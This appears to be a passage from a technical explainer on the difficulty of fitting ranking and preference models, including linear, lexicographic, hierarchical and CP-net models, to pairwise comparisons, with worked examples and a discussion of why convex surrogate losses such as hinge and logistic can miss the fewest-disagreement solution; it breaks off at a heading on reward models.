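*Learning to Order Things* tested the methods on 10,000 random data sets for each size from three to nine alternatives. The improved version came within about 5 per cent of the best possible agreement. In an application to combining web search results, the groups averaged fewer than five members. But a 5 per cent loss of agreement can roughly double the number of disagreements. If the best ranking reproduces 95 comparisons out of 100, one with 5 per cent less agreement reproduces about 90.

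If a person has compared every pair, a method based on the sorting algorithm QuickSort produces, on average, at most three times the minimum number of disagreements. It picks a random alternative as the pivot, puts everything that beats the pivot above it and everything else below, and then repeats this within each group.

The factor of three comes from cycles of three alternatives. The method contradicts "v over u" only when u beats the pivot and the pivot beats v, so the three form a cycle. Let q be the probability that a given cycle causes a disagreement, meaning that one of its members becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. Each member is equally likely to be that pivot, so the cycle causes the method to contradict each of its three comparisons with probability q/3. The method contradicts any comparison at most once, so the values of q/3 for all the cycles that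 contain a given comparison add up to at most 1. The best ranking contradicts at least one comparison in every cycle, so if we add these totals over the comparisons it contradicts, we count every cycle at least once. The sum of q/3 over all cycles is therefore at most the minimum number of disagreements. The expected number of disagreements is the sum of q, so it is at most three times the minimum.

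For any fixed ε > 0, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's method takes polynomial time to find a ranking of a complete data set with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements. Complete data help because, if every ranking of a large group contradicts a substantial share of the comparisons, an error that is small compared with the number of pairs is also small compared with the minimum. But the running time is exponential in 1/ε, as *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* notes, so high accuracy is impractical. Finding the exact minimum takes polynomial time for the special tournaments of Song and colleagues, but their bound on the running time grows like n⁹, which is about 20 trillion for thirty alternatives.

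For a few dozen alternatives, an exponential-time method can be the better choice. It finds the minimum number of disagreements for every subset of the alternatives, starting with the smallest. If alternative v is ranked last in a subset, the fewest possible disagreements are the minimum for the rest of the subset plus the number of comparisons in which v beats another member. The method tries each member as v and keeps the lowest total. Twenty-five alternatives have about 34 million subsets, compared with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings.

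*Exponential-Time Approximation (Schemes) for Vertex-Ordering Problems* (2025) presents a faster algorithm that finds an order with at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. It splits the alternatives into a top half and a bottom half, choosing the split that contradicts the fewest comparisons between the halves, and then finds the best order within each half. The factor of two holds because neither the disagreements between the halves nor the total within them can exceed the overall minimum. For n alternatives, the running time grows roughly like 1.73ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

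### Few features

Each comparison defines a plane in the space of weights. If the model has only a few features, a computer can find the exact minimum by checking every region between these planes.

With three features, the first plane creates two regions. If there are already k planes, they meet the next one in at most k lines through the origin, which divide it into at most 2k sectors. Each sector cuts an existing region in two, so the new plane adds at most 2k regions. For 100 comparisons, the total is at most

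2 + 2(1 + 2 + … + 99) = 9,902.

*Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) gives the general count, due to Thomas Cover. For N comparisons and n features, it is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N − 1, j) for j from 0 to n − 1. It grows very quickly with the number of features:

| Features | Most regions for 100 comparisons |
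|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 9,902 |
| 4 | 323,600 |
| 5 | 7,852,352 |
| 10 | about 3.8 trillion |
| 20 | about 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

We can search the regions by choosing n − 1 comparisons at a time and finding the weights that tie all of them. If the chosen comparisons' difference vectors are independent, these weights are unique apart from scale and sign. A tiny change to the weights can then reproduce all n − 1 chosen comparisons without affecting the rest, so we count the other comparisons that the weights reproduce and add n − 1. We then repeat the count with the signs of the weights reversed. As long as no n difference vectors lie in a common plane through the origin, every region has at least one of these weight vectors on its boundary, so the highest count is the best possible. With 100 comparisons and three features, there are 4,950 pairs to choose and fewer than a million weighted sums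 to check.

For the donor's data, which have two features, we tie one comparison at a time. The weights (2, 1) tie the comparison D over C, reproduce A over B and C over A, and contradict E over B. If we count the tie as an agreement, these weights agree with three comparisons. Moving them slightly, to (2.1, 0.8), reproduces all three without a tie.

*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) presents a method of this kind for linear classifiers. Its running time grows like N^(D+1) for N examples with D features, so it is practical for a handful of features but not for the hundreds that a detailed description of a programme might contain.

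### Integer programming

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To minimise disagreement, give each comparison a yes-or-no variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the model may contradict the comparison and 0 if it must reproduce it. The task is then to

minimise z₁ + … + z_N subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − Mzᵢ for every comparison.

M is a large constant. When zᵢ is 0, the constraint is the usual condition for an exact fit. When zᵢ is 1, the right-hand side is so low that all weights worth considering satisfy the constraint. Paul Brooks introduced a closely related model for support vector machines in 2011.

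A solver first lets each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme, whose minimum can't be higher than the true one. The solver then picks a variable, fixes it at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and repeats this with the other variables. It drops a branch once the branch's lower bound rules out improving on the best model found so far. If it runs out of time, it still returns a model and a lower bound. For example, a model with 12 disagreements and a bound of 9 has at most three more disagreements than the best model.

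The weak point of this formulation is its lower bound. In the relaxed problem, setting every weight to 0 and every zᵢ to 1/M satisfies all the constraints and gives an objective value of N/M. With 100 comparisons and M = 1,000, the solver's first lower bound is at most 0.1, whatever the true minimum. *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines* (2024) is about finding the smallest safe values of M, because they improve the bound and reduce the computing time. For rankings, M can equal the number of alternatives, since the weights can be whole numbers from 1 to that number.

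*Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) reports tests of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on a version of this problem that also penalises large weights. Several problems with 100 examples remained unsolved after ten minutes, and their lower bounds were still close to zero relative to the value of the best solution found. Gurobi solved none of the problems with 200 examples. A better formulation could solve larger problems, but 200 comparisons is a small data set for a preference learner.

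### Are real data this hard?

The hard data sets are designed to make any fast method fail, using pairs of almost opposite vectors or thousands of copies of the same alternative. Real donors' comparisons of programmes aren't designed this way, and the small groups in the web search data suggest that real problems can be much easier. Some theorems also support this view, though each assumes something about where the disagreements come from.

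In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) suppose that the alternatives have a true order and that a person compares every pair once. Each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. Their algorithm then has a high probability of finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers, and it runs in polynomial time for any fixed γ > 0.

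The algorithm works because random errors rarely move an alternative far. In the best ranking, each alternative is within about log n places of its true position. Once the algorithm has a roughly correct order, it only has to consider rearrangements over such short distances. The number of cases is exponential in log n, which is only polynomial in n. The bound on the running time is still enormous, because the exponent of n grows like 1/γ⁴, which is 10,000 if people are right 60 per cent of the time. Braverman and Mossel (2009) reduced this to slightly more than 1/γ³ in *Sorting from Noisy Information*. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) studies how to recover the order when the learner sees only a random selection of pairs.

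Linear models are also easier to fit if each answer has the same probability η < 1/2 of being reversed. A reversal turns the difference vector d into −d, so its expected value is (1 − 2η)d. Averages over many comparisons become shorter but still point in the same direction, and an algorithm can correct for the shortening. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala with the first efficient algorithm for this case, and Edith Cohen with one that returns a linear model.

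People probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. The Massart noise model allows for this by letting the probability of a reversal vary from pair to pair, as long as it never exceeds some η < 1/2. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) describes this as more realistic than a constant rate and traces the recent progress to a polynomial-time algorithm from 2019. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reduces the data that an efficient method needs when the noise-free answers have a margin.

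These methods guarantee an error rate close to η, the highest reversal rate, but the best model's error rate is the average reversal rate. For example, if one comparison in ten is close, and a donor reverses 40 per cent of close comparisons and 2 per cent of clear ones, the best model contradicts 5.8 per cent of the data, while the methods guarantee only that the error rate will be at most about 40 per cent.

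Other results allow any pattern of errors but restrict the features. If the difference vectors point equally often in every direction, Daniely's 2015 algorithm gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest error rate in polynomial time, for any fixed ε. Real features are rarely so evenly spread. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that getting very close to the lowest error rate remains hard as the number of features grows, even when the features follow a normal distribution and the classifier, like one for pairwise comparisons, has no threshold. This result assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as most researchers believe.

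The objection is therefore strongest when disagreements are slips. But a linear model can also disagree with judgements the donor made without slipping, because the donor likes programmes that concentrate on one goal. The model will then get the same kinds of pairs wrong every time, and asking about more such pairs won't average the errors away. The guarantees for random errors don't cover this case. That would matter with two hundred features, but with the donor's two, a sweep around the circle finds the minimum whatever caused the disagreements.

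## Are other preference models easier to fit?

An exact fit can be easier or harder to find with other model classes than with linear models. A few lines of code can test whether one exists for models in which the most important difference between two alternatives determines the preference. For some slightly richer models, that test is NP-complete. Minimising disagreement is NP-hard for every class described below.

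### Deciding by the most important difference

A lexicographic model ranks the features by importance and gives each one a direction, such as "more is better". To compare two alternatives, it finds the most important feature on which they differ and prefers the one that does better on it. Less important features then have no effect, however much the alternatives differ on them.

On any fixed data set, a linear model can make the same choices as a lexicographic one if its weights fall steeply enough from each feature to the next. The best lexicographic model therefore never has fewer disagreements than the best linear model, and it may have more. In each of the donor's four comparisons, one programme helps more people and the other is fairer. Whichever feature comes first in a lexicographic model decides all four comparisons and gets two wrong, whether the model prefers more or less of that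 feature, while the best linear model gets only one wrong.

A greedy method finds an exact fit if there is one:

1. Look for a feature and a direction that misorder none of the remaining comparisons and get at least one right.
2. Put that feature next in the order of importance and delete the comparisons it decides.
3. Repeat until no comparisons remain. If no feature qualifies, no lexicographic model fits.

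Suppose the donor now describes programmes by three yes-or-no features and makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Audited | Local | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited, non-local, large over unaudited, local, small | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Audited, local, large over audited, non-local, small | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Audited, non-local, small over audited, non-local, large | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last three columns contain the difference vectors. Neither "local" nor "large" can come first, because each one's column contains both a 1 and a −1, so either direction would misorder a comparison. "Audited is better" can come first, and it decides the top comparison. With that comparison removed, "local is better" can come next, and it decides the second. "Small is better" then decides the last. The linear weights (4, 2, −1) order every comparison the same way.

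The method never has to undo a choice. Suppose some lexicographic model fits all the remaining comparisons, but the method picks a feature f that this model ranks lower or uses in the opposite direction. Moving f to the top of the model, in the direction the method chose, gives a new model that also fits them all, so an exact fit is still possible. If the two alternatives in a comparison differ on f, the new model gets the comparison right, because the method checked this before choosing f. If they don't differ on f, then f didn't affect the old model's prediction and moving it changes nothing.

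If the method gets stuck, each feature that could still decide a comparison misorders at least one, whichever direction is preferred. Two comparisons per feature, one for each direction, prove this, so a failure also has a short certificate.

### Fewest errors with a lexicographic model

Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the lexicographic model with the fewest errors is NP-complete. We can see why from the data used earlier for feedback arc sets, in which each alternative has one feature that no other alternative has. If having a feature is always better than lacking it, a lexicographic model ranks these alternatives by the importance of their features, so it can produce any ranking. The minimum number of disagreements is again the size of the smallest feedback arc set, and the best lexicographic model still disagrees with two of the triangle's nine comparisons.

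This argument applies to any class of models that can produce every ranking of such alternatives and whose preferences never form a cycle. Making the class richer therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

With a moderate number of features, though, lexicographic models are much easier to fit than linear ones. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) gives an exact method. A feature decides a comparison only when the alternatives are equal on every more important feature, so the order of those more important features doesn't affect which comparisons it decides. The method therefore needs to store only the best order for each set of features. With ten features there are 1,024 sets, compared with about 3.6 million orders.

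The running time grows exponentially with the number of features but only linearly with the number of comparisons. Moussa and Liu tested the method on up to a million artificial comparisons with ten features, after reversing 15 per cent of the answers. It ran faster than their approximate genetic algorithm at every size tested. A linear model with ten features can have trillions of regions to search with only a hundred comparisons.

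A quicker alternative is to let the greedy method make mistakes by choosing at each step the feature that gets the most comparisons right. Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, compared this with exact minimisation on twelve data sets, using 250 comparisons from each. On ten of them, the greedy model's accuracy on other comparisons was within two percentage points of the exact model's. On a data set about mushrooms, the greedy model was 70.3 per cent accurate and the exact model was 84.8 per cent accurate.

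### Adding features together at each level

A hierarchical model has levels of importance, and each level can add up several features. George, Wilson and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models*, illustrate this with desserts. The numbers are percentages of the recommended daily intake, and lower is better:

| Dessert | Calories | Sugar | Fat | Sugar + fat |
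|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 10 | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| Chocolate cake | 13 | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Ice cream | 11 | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Suppose the top level is sugar plus fat and the next is calories. Cake and ice cream tie at the top level, and both beat pie there. Ice cream then ranks above cake on calories.

If each level holds one feature, the model is lexicographic, and the greedy method takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of comparisons. If levels may hold two or more features, deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-complete. The argument for never undoing a choice no longer works, because moving sugar to the top could break up a lower level that combines sugar with calories, and calories alone might misorder a comparison that the two together ordered correctly.

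An exact fit is easy to find for lexicographic and linear models but hard to find for hierarchical models, which lie between them. Hierarchical models include all lexicographic models, and George and colleagues note that a weighted sum with extreme weights can represent any hierarchical model. A linear programme can adjust its weights continuously, whereas each feature in a hierarchical model must go wholly into one level or be left out. The linear programme is still a useful first test, because if no linear model fits exactly, no hierarchical model does either.

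### When importance depends on the alternative

Someone buying a computer might care most about colour if it is a laptop, but most about the disc drive if it is a desktop. She might also prefer yellow laptops but black desktops. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) extended lexicographic models to such cases by arranging the features in a tree. Branches can differ in the order of importance of the features, in which value of a feature is preferred, or in both.

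They determined the complexity of finding an exact fit for six classes:

| | Directions known in advance | Directions unknown, same in every branch | Directions may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One order of importance** | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| **Order may vary** | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |

Minimising disagreement is NP-complete for all six.

The exception arises because a choice in one branch can leave another branch with no valid choice. Suppose the buyer prefers a yellow laptop with a DVD writer both to a black laptop with a DVD reader and to a yellow one with a reader. Among desktops, she prefers black with a reader to yellow with a writer, and black with a writer to yellow with a reader. The greedy method might put the type of computer first, then choose colour for laptops, with yellow better. Yellow must then be better for desktops too, which contradicts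 both desktop comparisons. The drive can't come first for desktops either, because those comparisons favour opposite drives. If the method had started the laptop branch with the drive, it would have settled both laptop comparisons without fixing which colour is better.

If directions may vary, yellow laptops and black desktops don't conflict. If the directions are known, the method can't choose the wrong one.

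To prove the NP-completeness result, Booth and colleagues add features that give every comparison its own branch. Each branch can have its own order of importance, so the model can fit a comparison as long as at least one feature's direction favours the preferred alternative. But every branch must use the same direction for a given feature, so choosing the directions is a satisfiability problem, with a variable for each feature and a clause for each comparison.

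### Rules that hold other things equal

The same satisfiability problem appears in conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net is a set of rules about single features, such as "other things equal, an audited programme is better". A rule can depend on other features, as in "if the programme is large, local is better". The rules don't rank the features by importance, so they leave many trade-offs undecided.

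In 2009, Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, studied separable CP-nets, in which no rule depends on another feature. With yes-or-no features, such a network ranks one alternative above another only if it is better on every feature on which they differ. Because the network leaves all other pairs unranked, they define three ways in which it can be compatible with a set of comparisons:

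- **Implied.** The network itself ranks every pair as the person did. Deciding whether such a network exists takes polynomial time.
- **Strongly compatible.** A single complete ranking obeys all the rules and agrees with every comparison. Deciding whether such a network exists is NP-complete.
- **Weakly compatible.** For each comparison taken alone, some complete ranking obeys all the rules and agrees with it. Deciding whether such a network exists is also NP-complete.

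Only an implied set of comparisons has an exact fit in the sense used so far. This is easy to test, because each comparison fixes the direction of every feature on which the pair differs, and we only have to check that no feature gets two directions. Weak compatibility requires only one favourable feature per comparison, so finding the directions is again the satisfiability problem. That problem is easy if no pair differs on more than two features, but Lang and Mengin note that finding the network weakly compatible with the most comparisons is still NP-hard.

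No separable network implies the donor's three comparisons of audited, local and large programmes, because the top comparison requires the rule "non-local is better" and the next requires "local is better". But the comparisons are strongly compatible with the rules "audited is better", "local is better" and "small is better", since the lexicographic ranking obeys all three rules. If the donor later gave the opposite answer to the top comparison, the enlarged data would still be weakly compatible with these rules, but not strongly compatible with any set of rules, because no ranking agrees with both answers.

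Lang and Mengin argue that requiring a CP-net to imply every comparison can be too strict. A person may prefer getting rich in bad weather to staying poor in good weather, and no CP-net can express that wealth matters more. But looser definitions of fit count a comparison as fitted even when the network makes no prediction about it.

Even under the strict definition, finding the network that implies the most comparisons is NP-hard. Suppose again that each alternative has one feature of its own, and that the data contain both "x over y" and "y over x" for certain pairs. A network implies one of the two comparisons if one alternative's feature is good and the other's is bad, and otherwise implies neither. Finding the best network therefore means labelling each feature good or bad so that as many of these pairs as possible have different labels. This is maximum cut, a standard NP-hard problem.

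Conditional rules don't make learning easier in general. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning CP-nets from pairwise comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, CP-nets can be learned efficiently if the two alternatives in every comparison differ on just one feature, the network's dependencies contain no cycle, and each rule depends on at most a fixed number of other features.

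### Discarding rules instead of comparisons

Sometimes people state the rules themselves, and the rules conflict. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, ask which rules to discard. Their rules can be conditional, and can also state that one feature matters more than others. One of their examples, translated into aid programmes, has five rules:

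1. Audited is better, whether or not the programmes are local.
2. Among local programmes, audited is better.
3. Among unaudited programmes, local is better.
4. Non-local is better.
5. Unaudited is better.

If we draw an arrow from the better alternative to the worse one for each pair these rules rank, the arrows form eight cycles. Discarding rule 5 and either rule 3 or rule 4 removes them all. Rule 3 ranks only one pair and rule 4 ranks two, so discarding rule 3 keeps more of the ranking.

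Rauer and colleagues prove that discarding the fewest rules is NP-complete, and so is discarding rules to lose the fewest arrows. Both results take the whole graph of alternatives as the input. That graph has 2ⁿ alternatives for n yes-or-no features, so it can be far larger than the list of rules. If the input is only the list, even checking for a cycle is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

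Finding a smallest feedback arc set doesn't solve the problem directly. One rule can create many arrows, and several rules can create the same arrow, so the arrows left after deleting a feedback arc set may not match any set of rules. Rauer and colleagues instead use an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for each rule and each arrow. Every cycle must lose at least one arrow, and an arrow is removed only if all the rules that create it are removed.

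Because a graph can have exponentially many cycles, the method starts with a few. It solves the programme for those, removes the chosen rules and looks for remaining cycles. It adds any it finds and solves again, until none remain. The solution is then optimal, because adding the other cycles could not have lowered the minimum.

Each test combined three randomly generated CP-nets to imitate three people with different preferences. The largest tests had nine features, about 470 rules and 4,000 arrows, and finding the fewest rules to discard took 66 to 86 seconds. An integer programme for the ordinary feedback arc set problem took more than 10,000 seconds on a graph of this size. The method had to discard 34 to 37 per cent of the rules in these tests, but real people's preferences may conflict less than randomly generated ones.

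Across the CP-net tests, discarding as few rules as possible removed on average only 6 per cent more arrows than necessary. Removing as few arrows as possible discarded 61 per cent more rules than necessary, so minimising the number of discarded rules was the better compromise.

### Learning from choices

An online shop may know only what its customers bought, not what they rejected. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) look for the lexicographic order that places the chosen items as high as possible on average. They assume that people choose an item more often the higher it ranks in their true order. For ordinary lexicographic models, with one order of importance for the features and fixed preferences for each feature's values, they find the best order in polynomial time.

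With yes-or-no features, the method treats the more common value of each feature as the better one. It then ranks the features, starting with the one whose less common value is rarest. Suppose donors chose 100 programmes, of which 90 were audited, 70 were local and 60 were large. The best order is then audited, local, large.

There are eight possible kinds of programme. An unaudited programme falls four places in the ranking, a non-local one two places and a small one a single place. These losses add up, so the average position of the chosen programmes is

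1 + 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.4.

Putting "local" first would raise it to 2.8. We can calculate the average from how often each value occurs, without knowing which values occur together. But in pairwise data, whether a feature decides a comparison depends on which features are more important than it, so we can't score the features separately.

Fargier and colleagues conjecture that finding the best tree may be NP-hard in general, so the easy result may not extend to every lexicographic model. Their method minimises an average position instead of a number of disagreements, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results for comparisons.

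### What a richer class buys

Enlarging a model class can't increase the minimum number of disagreements, because every model in the old class is still available. For the donor's original four comparisons, moving from lexicographic to linear models removes one of the two disagreements, and adding the product of the two features removes the other.

A richer class adds more agreement on some data sets than on others. Liu and Truszczynski used the greedy method to fit both simple lexicographic models and trees in which importance and direction may vary. They built the comparisons from labelled data, for example by ranking every good credit risk above every bad one. On held-out comparisons, the trees were more accurate on all twelve data sets, by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. On the German credit data, accuracy rose from 74.3 to 75.7 per cent, while the average number of preferences in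 the model grew from about 10 to 190.

A richer class also makes an exact fit less informative. Booth and colleagues show that, with ten yes-or-no features, a fully conditional tree can reproduce every possible combination of answers to some sets of 1,023 pairs. A model with a single order of importance and one direction per feature cannot do this for any set of more than ten pairs. A tree's exact fit to one of those larger sets would be no evidence that the person thinks that way.

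For passive learning from comparisons, the classes compare as follows:

| Model class | Deciding whether all comparisons fit | Minimising disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Polynomial: greedy method | NP-hard |
| Conditional lexicographic, order may vary, unknown directions may not | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Other conditional lexicographic classes above | Polynomial: greedy method | NP-hard |
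| Hierarchical, two or more features per level | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Linear | Polynomial: linear programme | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary score for each alternative | Polynomial: topological sorting | NP-hard |
| Separable CP-net, comparisons implied | Polynomial: check for clashing directions | NP-hard |
| Separable CP-net, strongly compatible | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Separable CP-net, weakly compatible | NP-complete | NP-hard |

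## What do practical methods minimise instead?

Practical methods replace the number of disagreements with a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise. For linear models the usual surrogates are convex, so a computer can find their minimum quickly, but the resulting model may contradict far more comparisons than necessary. Developers also use one of these surrogates, the logistic loss, to train reward models for language models. These reward models are neural networks rather than linear models, so training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

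### The hinge and logistic losses

Counting disagreements charges 1 for every comparison whose weighted sum w · d is zero or negative, and nothing for the rest. A small change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives no clue about which way to move. The two most common surrogates do give one:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − w · d)
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−w · d)), with the natural logarithm

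| Weighted sum | Disagreement | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 11 | 10.00 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Both losses charge more the further a comparison lies on the wrong side, without limit.

The logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. With linear scores, that model gives the observed answer the probability

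1 / (1 + e^(−w · d)).

The negative logarithm of this probability is log(1 + e^(−w · d)), the logistic loss. If the answers are independent, the total logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the weights that minimise it make the recorded answers most probable.

To minimise the hinge loss, we give each comparison an unknown ξᵢ ≥ 0, require w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and minimise the sum of the ξᵢ. This is an ordinary linear programme. The integer programme for minimum disagreement had Mzᵢ in place of ξᵢ, with zᵢ equal to 0 or 1. If zᵢ may be a fraction, the two programmes are essentially the same, so the solver's weak first lower bound was the smallest hinge loss divided by M.

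Both totals are convex for linear models, because the weighted sum w · d is linear in the weights, each loss is a convex function of that sum, and a sum of convex functions is convex. A computer can therefore start from any weights and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the total. For the logistic loss, each comparison moves the weights in the direction of its difference vector, by an amount proportional to the probability that the current model gives to the opposite answer, so comparisons that the model already gets right with confidence barely change the weights.

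When an exact fit exists, reducing the surrogate losses leads towards one. Every disagreement adds at least 1 to the hinge loss, so the total can reach zero only at an exact fit. The logistic loss has no minimum in this case, because doubling the weights of an exact fit always lowers it. Programs therefore penalise large weights or stop early.

No weights fit all four of the donor's comparisons. The logistic loss is lowest at weights of about (1.41, 0.63), which contradict only E over B and so minimise disagreement. Minimising the hinge loss does not guarantee this, because many weights reach its lowest total of 3. They include (3.5, 1.5), with one disagreement, and (0.5, 0), with two. Adding a very small penalty on large weights, of the kind support vector machines use, selects (0.5, 0), which ignores fairness.

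### A minimum in the wrong place

Suppose the alternatives have a single feature. In three comparisons, the preferred alternative's value is 1 higher than the other's, and in a fourth it is 10 lower, so the difference vectors are +1, +1, +1 and −10. Any positive weight contradicts only the fourth comparison, while any negative weight contradicts the first three.

The total logistic loss for a weight w is

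3 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(10w)).

At w = 0 the model gives both answers to every comparison a probability of 1/2, so each comparison contributes −d/2 to the slope. The total slope is −(1 + 1 + 1 − 10)/2 = 3.5. Because the slope is positive and the loss is convex, the minimum lies at a negative weight, about −0.164. The hinge loss has its minimum at −0.1. Minimising either surrogate leaves three disagreements, when one was possible.

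In effect, each comparison counts in proportion to the size of its difference, so the −10 outweighs the other three. This is reasonable under the Bradley–Terry model, because if the true weight were 1, someone would choose an alternative that was worse by 10 only about once in 22,000 times. But the evidence for a negative weight is weak. The data have a probability of 8.1 per cent at the best negative weight, compared with almost 6.25 per cent at positive weights close to zero.

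The failure doesn't depend on which convex loss we use. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct similar one-dimensional data for linear classifiers. For example, take 99 comparisons with a difference of 1 and one with a difference of −100. The differences add up to −1, so for every convex loss that slopes downwards at zero, the total loss falls as the weight moves from zero to negative. Minimising the loss therefore gives a negative weight, which contradicts 99 comparisons, although any positive weight would contradict only one.

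They also prove a guarantee for less extreme data, with the features scaled so that no difference vector is longer than 1. Suppose some weights of length B give a weighted sum of at least 1 for all but a fraction ν of the comparisons. Each exception has a hinge loss of at most B + 1 and the other comparisons have none, so the average loss of these weights is at most (B + 1)ν. The weights that minimise the hinge loss have an average loss no higher than this. Each comparison they contradict has a loss of at least 1, so they contradict at most a fraction (B + 1)ν of the data.

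With 99 differences of 1 and one of −10, B is 10 and ν is 1 per cent, so the guarantee is 11 per cent. If the −10 becomes −100, B rises to 100 and the guarantee becomes 101 per cent, which is useless. Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of two. The logistic loss behaves similarly when B is large. The squared hinge loss is worse because its error can grow with the square of B, and the error of the exponential loss, e^(−w · d), can grow exponentially with B.

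Scaling every difference vector to length 1 before fitting is an easy remedy in the one-feature example. The scaling doesn't change which comparisons a model reproduces, and the fitted model then agrees with the majority. It can't be a general remedy, because minimising disagreement is just as hard when all the vectors have the same length.

### When the surrogate is right

If the person's choices follow a linear Bradley–Terry model, minimising the logistic loss on enough data also minimises the expected number of disagreements. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the model's probability for each choice matches the person's, and the true weights achieve this for every pair at once. The fitted model then always predicts the more likely choice, and no rule can do better on average. On a particular finite data set, different weights may still have the fewest disagreements.

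Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse what happens when the true probabilities don't follow a Bradley–Terry model. Fitting then gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to those probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Pairs that people compare more often count for more, so the result depends partly on how the pairs were chosen.

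They tested this on artificial data, some generated by a Bradley–Terry model and some by an altered version that no Bradley–Terry model can represent. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first kind of data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the second. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining gap came from the model, and more data would not have closed it.

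### Why no tractable surrogate always works

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it on ever more data always brings the expected number of disagreements to its minimum, provided the learner can give each alternative any score. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) proved in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that, unless P = NP, a surrogate that can be minimised in polynomial time cannot in general be consistent for pairwise disagreement.

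The argument uses the feedback arc set problem. Finding the scores with the fewest expected disagreements is NP-hard. The expected number of disagreements depends only on the ranking the scores produce, so it can take only finitely many values. Scores that come close enough to minimising a consistent surrogate therefore give an optimal ranking, so a fast way of minimising the surrogate would solve the NP-hard problem.

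One might hope that surrogates fail only on badly tangled data. Duchi and colleagues show that they also fail when the best ranking is obvious. Suppose people compare three programmes, H, J and L, with these results:

| Judgement | Number of times |
|---|---|
| H over J | 10 |
| H over L | 50 |
| L over H | 30 |
| J over L | 4 |

The ranking H, J, L contradicts only the 30 judgements of L over H. No ranking contradicts fewer, because every ranking contradicts either those 30 or the 50 judgements of H over L. The data also meet a strict low-noise condition, because H's lead over L (20 judgements) is at least as large as the sum of H's lead over J (10) and J's lead over L (4).

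The logistic loss nevertheless ranks L above J. Its best scores are about 0 for H, −0.64 for L and −1.12 for J, which leaves 34 disagreements. J lost all ten of its comparisons with H, while L won 30 of its 80 against H, and this indirect evidence outweighs the four direct comparisons that J won. The hinge loss gives J and L equal scores, which also leaves 34 disagreements because ties count as disagreements. Scaling can't help because all the difference vectors already have the same length.

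This second result doesn't rely on P ≠ NP. It covers every surrogate that sums a convex penalty on each comparison's score difference, apart from some losses too badly behaved to be useful. Surrogates that require a wider score gap for a stronger preference also fail.

Duchi and colleagues propose a different loss that rewards score differences in proportion to the number of judgements behind them and penalises large scores. Minimising it ranks the alternatives by total wins minus total defeats. In the example, H has 30, J has −6 and L has −24, so this method finds the best ranking. When the pairwise majorities contain no cycle, the loss is consistent if and only if the majority winner of every pair also has the higher total. This condition fails in the earlier example where 98 alternatives beat c and c beats 100 others, because c still has the highest total.

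A later paper, *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012), recommends combining many people's comparisons into fuller data, such as a relevance score for every item, before fitting anything. Consistent convex surrogates exist for some measures that compare a ranking with such scores. Those measures give most weight to the top of the list, which suits search engines, so the problem becomes more tractable because the goal is no longer to minimise disagreement with the individual comparisons.

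### Reward models

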